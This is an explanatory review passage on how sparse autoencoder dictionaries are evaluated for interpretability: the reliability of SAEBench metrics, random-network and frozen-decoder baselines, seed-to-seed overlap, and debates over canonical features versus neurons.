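Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which can use gender to predict profession. The researcher removes the $N$ latents most closely associated with gender and tests the classifier on biographies where gender and profession are independent. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

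$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The researcher removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If the targeted classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of five, the score is 0.15.

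In May 2026, Chanin examined how much each of these scores changes when someone repeats the test, whether it can rank similar dictionaries, and whether it agrees with the ground truth on synthetic data.

To measure the noise from repetition, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about

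$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For sae-probes with five latents, this is 0.008. For TPP with ten latents removed, it is about 0.039, which is larger than the score itself.

This threshold covers only the noise in the test. Retraining the same kind of autoencoder from a different random start also changes the scores. Chanin therefore trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each, and saved checkpoints during training. The last column of the table gives the share of each score's variance that comes from real differences between the four versions.

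| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference | Variance due to the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | 27% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | 25% |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.004 | 25% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 16% |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 | 2% |
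| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 9% |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 | 10% |

Chanin calculated that pure noise would produce a share above 20% in fewer than one in 1,000 tries. Only seven of the 34 scores had shares above 20%: four measures of reconstruction or live latents, the two sae-probes scores in the table, and the RAVEL average. Even for the two sae-probes scores, nearly three quarters of the variance came from the random start and the choice of checkpoint. For nine of the 34 scores, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. Choosing the best of the four versions at random in each run would give this result 38% of the time.

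The scores agreed more when the dictionaries differed widely. On four autoencoders of two designs and two sparsity levels, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. On the four similar Matryoshka autoencoders it was 0.08, so the choice of score largely determined the ranking. Many published improvements to autoencoders involve similarly small changes, and one set of SAEBench results is weak evidence that such a change helps.

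Some scores also fell as training proceeded. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP got worse during training for all four autoencoders, even though they were very different. SCR got worse for two of them even at its standard setting of ten latents. Choosing a checkpoint by these scores would mean stopping training early or not training at all.

### Agreement with synthetic truth

Chanin compared the scores with ground truth by training 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, where the planted features are known, and building versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for it. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and two measures of recovery. MCC measures how well the latents' directions match the planted features, and F1 measures how well the latents match them in when they are active.

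| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one planted feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, one planted feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
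| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |

TPP fails at its standard setting because its scores don't correlate with how well the dictionary's directions match the planted ones (MCC), and they correlate negatively with how accurately the dictionary's latents activate. The correlation with MCC rose to 0.42 when the test used planted features so rare that the dictionary wasn't expected to learn them. Chanin suggests that TPP may be picking up some mixing between the features a dictionary has learned and those it hasn't.

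SCR looks acceptable at ten latents, but it gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On other versions of the synthetic data, its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each figure comes from only five autoencoders. The reversal at 500 latents may happen because a good dictionary puts gender into a few latents, so removing 500 also removes hundreds that carry other information, including some about profession. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

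Chanin recommends against using either score and considers sae-probes the most reliable. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original sparse probing, and chooses each classifier's settings by cross-validation. The synthetic results come from a simplified version of sparse probing, so they are only indirect evidence that sae-probes scores agree with the ground truth. Automated interpretability and RAVEL could not be included in this comparison because they need real language.

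Sparse probing can also miss faults in a dictionary. On single planted features, accuracy with 16 latents was above 99% for almost every autoencoder, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't test the latents' directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a real dictionary, so that each latent pointed the wrong way, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretability score at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Someone who plans to steer a model therefore needs RAVEL or a similar test as well.

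The audit weakens some earlier comparisons. In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of SAEBench's eight measures, including SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption. Without SCR and TPP, there is less evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders, but their results on RAVEL and absorption still support them.

### Concepts that nobody listed

All of these tests use concepts that somebody thought to include. For proteins, Simon and Zou found that Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for fewer than 20% of the latents in their dictionaries. Some of the remaining latents may be meaningless, and others may respond to parts of concepts that the database labels only as a whole. But some represent concepts missing from the list. One group of latents matched no Swiss-Prot concept, yet all of them responded to glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes.

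Such latents can also reveal errors in the labels. If a latent for a binding site is active on a protein whose binding site nobody has annotated, the test counts this as a false positive, which lowers the latent's measured precision. Simon and Zou used activations like these to suggest missing annotations.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can therefore reply that coverage tests measure the wrong thing. A researcher who can already name a concept and label examples of it can train a probe, which will usually detect the concept better than a dictionary feature. A dictionary is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. This is a good reason to use dictionaries for exploration even where probes do better on every listed concept, and the protein results support it.

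Coverage of a list of known concepts gives some evidence about concepts that aren't on the list. An autoencoder's training doesn't use the list, so a dictionary that misses 40% of the listed concepts of a certain frequency and strength will probably miss a similar share of comparable unlisted ones. But the listed concepts may not be representative. People tend to list concepts that have names and come up often, which a dictionary is also most likely to learn, so coverage of the list probably overestimates coverage of the rest.

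## Random baselines and whether there is one true set of features

A detection score of 0.90 isn't evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned if a dictionary for a network that has learned nothing scores just as high. Statisticians call this kind of comparison with a deliberately meaningless alternative a null test.

Some earlier results pass the random-baseline test. Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries for a chess model did far better than one for a model with random weights. The gaps have been much smaller in larger language models.

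### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Normal | Normal |
| Initial | From before training began | Normal |
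| Randomized | Random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix | Normal |
| Randomized except embeddings | Random, apart from the trained vectors that stand for tokens | Normal |
| Noise control | Normal | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result.

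The noise control shows that the scoring method doesn't score everything highly. A latent can score well only if the network's activations depend consistently on the text, and a random network's activations do. The word "small" always enters as the same vector, and the random weights transform that vector in the same way each time, so a latent can easily track "small".

To check whether the randomized versions had mostly single-token latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

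$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomized models. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, so the difference was visible in individual latents even where it was not visible in the averages.

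Descriptions can also make a simple latent sound more abstract than it is. One latent in the randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model activated most strongly on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. Someone who read only the description might think that an untrained network had a concept of authority.

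A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that these dictionaries describe random networks correctly. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, $\mathbf{z}$ holds their mostly zero strengths and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

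The directions have changed, but the sparse strengths $\mathbf{z}$ are the same. In small simulations, random networks with a nonlinear step even seemed to make their inputs sparser. A dictionary may therefore recover structure in language that a random network merely preserves.

This is a good answer to the charge that autoencoders find patterns in noise, but giving it means conceding that a high average score doesn't show what the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept both points, and say that dictionaries for trained models may capture more than those for random ones.

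### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and instead prevented part of the dictionary from learning. They trained dictionaries on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with three baselines for each:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, every latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ stays random. Training still determines when the latent is active.
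- In the frozen encoder baseline, each latent reads a random direction in the activations. Training sets only its threshold and the direction it writes.
- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, $\mathbf{d}_i$ can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

In the main results, the best baseline for each test scored close to full training: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (measured by RAVEL). The results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show that no single baseline did this well on every test.

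| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, probing accuracy in 21 and editing scores in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per dictionary, so a nonsignificant difference may still be real. It is too strong to say that the baselines as a group "match" full training. But guessing gives 0.50 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder reproduced about 86% of full training's advantage over chance (0.19 of 0.22). A probing score of 0.72 alone is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the right directions.

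The editing scores on Llama 3 8B are even less informative. A fully trained JumpReLU dictionary scored 0.53, while one of the frozen-decoder dictionaries scored 0.49 even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance. An edit that changes nothing can score about 0.50 on RAVEL, so the test could barely distinguish the two dictionaries.

All of the baselines still learn, so they rule out less than their names suggest. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of those two scores, and that baseline did worse. Only about 30% of its latents in the BatchTopK dictionary scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

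Even a random encoder direction can pick out something recognizable, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all of the variation were spread evenly over 50 directions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.55 with any given concept's direction. If it were spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, the cosine would be about 0.09. Sparse probing picks the best latent for each concept, so a large dictionary benefits from offering more candidates.

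The soft-frozen decoder also has some freedom, because each latent can turn as long as it keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A latent at that limit can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to its starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$, but this counts only directions that a latent could match exactly. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine from 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 but the editing score fell only to 0.68. The freedom to turn therefore explains at most part of the baseline's success.

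Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap for each metric. This requires at least three extra training runs, and more with repeats, but that is little work compared with building further research on a dictionary that learned little.

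They also noticed that after only 5% of training, a JumpReLU dictionary had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, although most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If directions stay near where they start, training from a different random start should produce a different dictionary.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

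By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the others. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would be unique ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So latents differ greatly in how repeatable they are, and the ones that are active most often tend to recur in every dictionary.

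Many of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary was nearly unrelated. A single training run therefore misses some features that another would find.

Overlap also depends on the method, so the 30% for Llama 3 8B reflects one training recipe as well as the model. Overlap fell in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred.

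Training on more data also makes dictionaries more consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, and interpretability scores did not consistently improve with data. Stopping training once the usual scores leveled off would therefore produce a dictionary whose latents mostly lack a strict match in the reference.

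Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge on the same latents as the data grow, under four conditions. Both must be trained on the same objective, the samples must represent that objective accurately, training must reach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. When dictionaries disagree, at least one condition has failed or there isn't enough data, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

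The matching rates may overstate some of the disagreement. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another uses the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each can represent every point in the plane, but no latent in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so none counts as shared. Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gerasimov and colleagues in real dictionaries, where the latents that did not recur contributed little to the reconstruction and clustered in subspaces that did recur.

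### Splitting and recombining

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). They tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that reduces the reconstruction error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increases the error duplicates information already there.

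For GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, the larger dictionaries had some latents that captured information the smaller ones missed, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Other latents represented information the smaller ones already captured, but differently. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of one latent in a smaller dictionary. Others resembled several latents at once, which suggests that training had combined them.

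Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary even though it contains no new information and no longer has a latent for blue in general.

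Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". These parts resembled latents in smaller dictionaries.

This is good evidence that the directions have shared components, but weaker evidence that the model has no Einstein feature of its own. A model could use a separate feature for Einstein whose direction partly aligns with the "scientist" direction, because similar things tend to have similar effects on the model's output. Distinguishing these possibilities would require intervening on the model, such as by changing the "scientist" component and checking what happens to facts that apply only to Einstein.

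### The case for one true set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this variation is compatible with a single true set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ features, and that the features' directions are distinct enough that the activation determines which features are active. They also assume that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Their computer-checked theorem implies that no comparably well-behaved dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents would need at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs.

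The theorem's assumptions exclude the colored shapes example because no object in it is both blue and red, so some combinations of features never occur. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single latent for blue squares could no longer reproduce both. The theorem therefore applies best where features combine freely, which they don't in much of language.

A second result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small. With suitable sparsity and well-behaved data, a good dictionary of $m$ latents should contain feature $i$ if

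$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature is active, $C$ is a constant, and $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee grows slowly. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.5}$, a dictionary must be eight times as large to double the guaranteed number of features, though simulated dictionaries did much better than this.

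Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually zero.

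Their theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. The best latent for the prefix "a" covered 96% of inputs starting with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 latents, 24% in one of 2,048 and 95% in one of 131,072. But the largest dictionaries also had more active latents per text. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same number of active latents, the dip disappeared, so too few active latents may have caused the splitting.

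These results are the best evidence so far that dictionaries have a stable core. They don't show that the remaining latents will also become stable. They also come from embedding models, so the theory still needs testing on the activations of models that generate text.

Better training might reduce the disagreement between seeds. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, point out that a standard encoder has to guess all the latents' values in one step. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for the best values $f_i \ge 0$ on each input separately:

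$$\min_{f \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c} - \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

It then corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes, updates the directions and repeats. It also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

ConSDL recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On four small vision and language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84, and the latents' values had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six standard designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure.

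Agreement between seeds closely tracked true recovery in the synthetic tests, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for values. Agreement doesn't prove recovery, though, because principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, whether or not the model uses them. ConSDL's results still depend on dictionary size, so repeatable training doesn't show which level of detail is right. For example, one "golden retriever" latent in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies.

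### The case for useful coordinates

Paulo and Belrose conclude the opposite from the variation between seeds. They regard a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up activation space, as one might sort the same documents by topic or by author. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

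The dependence on size supports this view better than the dependence on seeds does. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to training getting stuck in one of many imperfect solutions. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data did have a true set of features, and most designs still failed to find it. Disagreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that no true set exists. Stronger evidence would be if even the best available training produced several different dictionaries that were equally sparse and equally good at reconstructing the activations and predicting the effects of interventions.

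Anyone who takes this view also needs to state what the dictionary is for. If any division of activation space can count as useful, no result could show that a dictionary is bad. A researcher who chooses a dictionary to detect fraud, for example, should show that it beats a frozen baseline and a simple probe at that task.

### The case for neurons

Cammarata thinks the model's own neurons are the natural units, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary. He roughly estimates that 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and 7% have two related jobs.

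Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect more related cases. One neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think them unrelated. Cammarata also disputes the example that first introduced superposition, a circuit in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. He reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

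The network's structure is another reason to prefer neurons. Arora and colleagues explain that an MLP layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them. Neurons are also part of the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

The same argument implies that this view supplies natural units for only part of the network. The layer's output is a mixture of neurons and has no special directions of its own. When Arora and colleagues used the individual numbers in that output as units, they needed about 100 times as many of them as neurons to explain the same behavior. The residual stream and attention outputs are not made of MLP neurons either.

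Neurons also pass the seed test trivially, because reading them requires no new training. The same is true of neurons in an untrained network, so the claim that neurons have meaningful functions needs a randomized baseline as much as any claim about latents does.

### What the measures mean under each view

The precision and recall of a description mean the same thing under all three views, because we can measure a unit's activity whether or not the unit is a true feature. The views differ on what to do about a bad score. Suppose someone describes the latent for blue squares as "blue", and blue objects are squares, circles and triangles equally often. The description has a recall of 1 and a precision of one third.

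When a latent responds to blue squares, someone who believes in one true set of features may consider the dictionary flawed because it lacks separate latents for "blue" and "square". Those who treat latents as useful coordinates can instead rename the latent "blue square" and keep it if the task calls for it. If the unit were a neuron, only its description could change.

Completeness changes more.

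| View | A complete set contains | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One true set | Every feature the model uses | Recovery in realistic synthetic data, and agreement between independent dictionaries |
| Useful coordinates | Enough features for a stated task | Performance on that task compared with baselines |
| Neurons | Every neuron, by definition | The share of neurons that researchers understand, or the share of a behavior that a group of neurons explains |

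If there is one true set of features, disagreement between seeds means that no one can call either of Paulo and Belrose's first two Pythia dictionaries both complete and free of artifacts. If both dictionaries contained a separate latent for every true feature, those latents would match, so true features could make up at most 42% of either dictionary. Otherwise, at least one dictionary is incomplete.

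For a group of neurons or latents that is meant to explain one behavior, Arora and colleagues use two measures. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, and replace ablated units with their average values. If $M$ is the whole model, $C$ the chosen group, $\overline{C}$ everything else and $\varnothing$ the model with all the units ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

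A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1. Confusingly, its completeness is 0, because nothing outside the group should be able to produce the behavior. Suppose the preference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the group intact and 1.4 with only the group ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both for subject-verb agreement, but the test covered only four sentence patterns.
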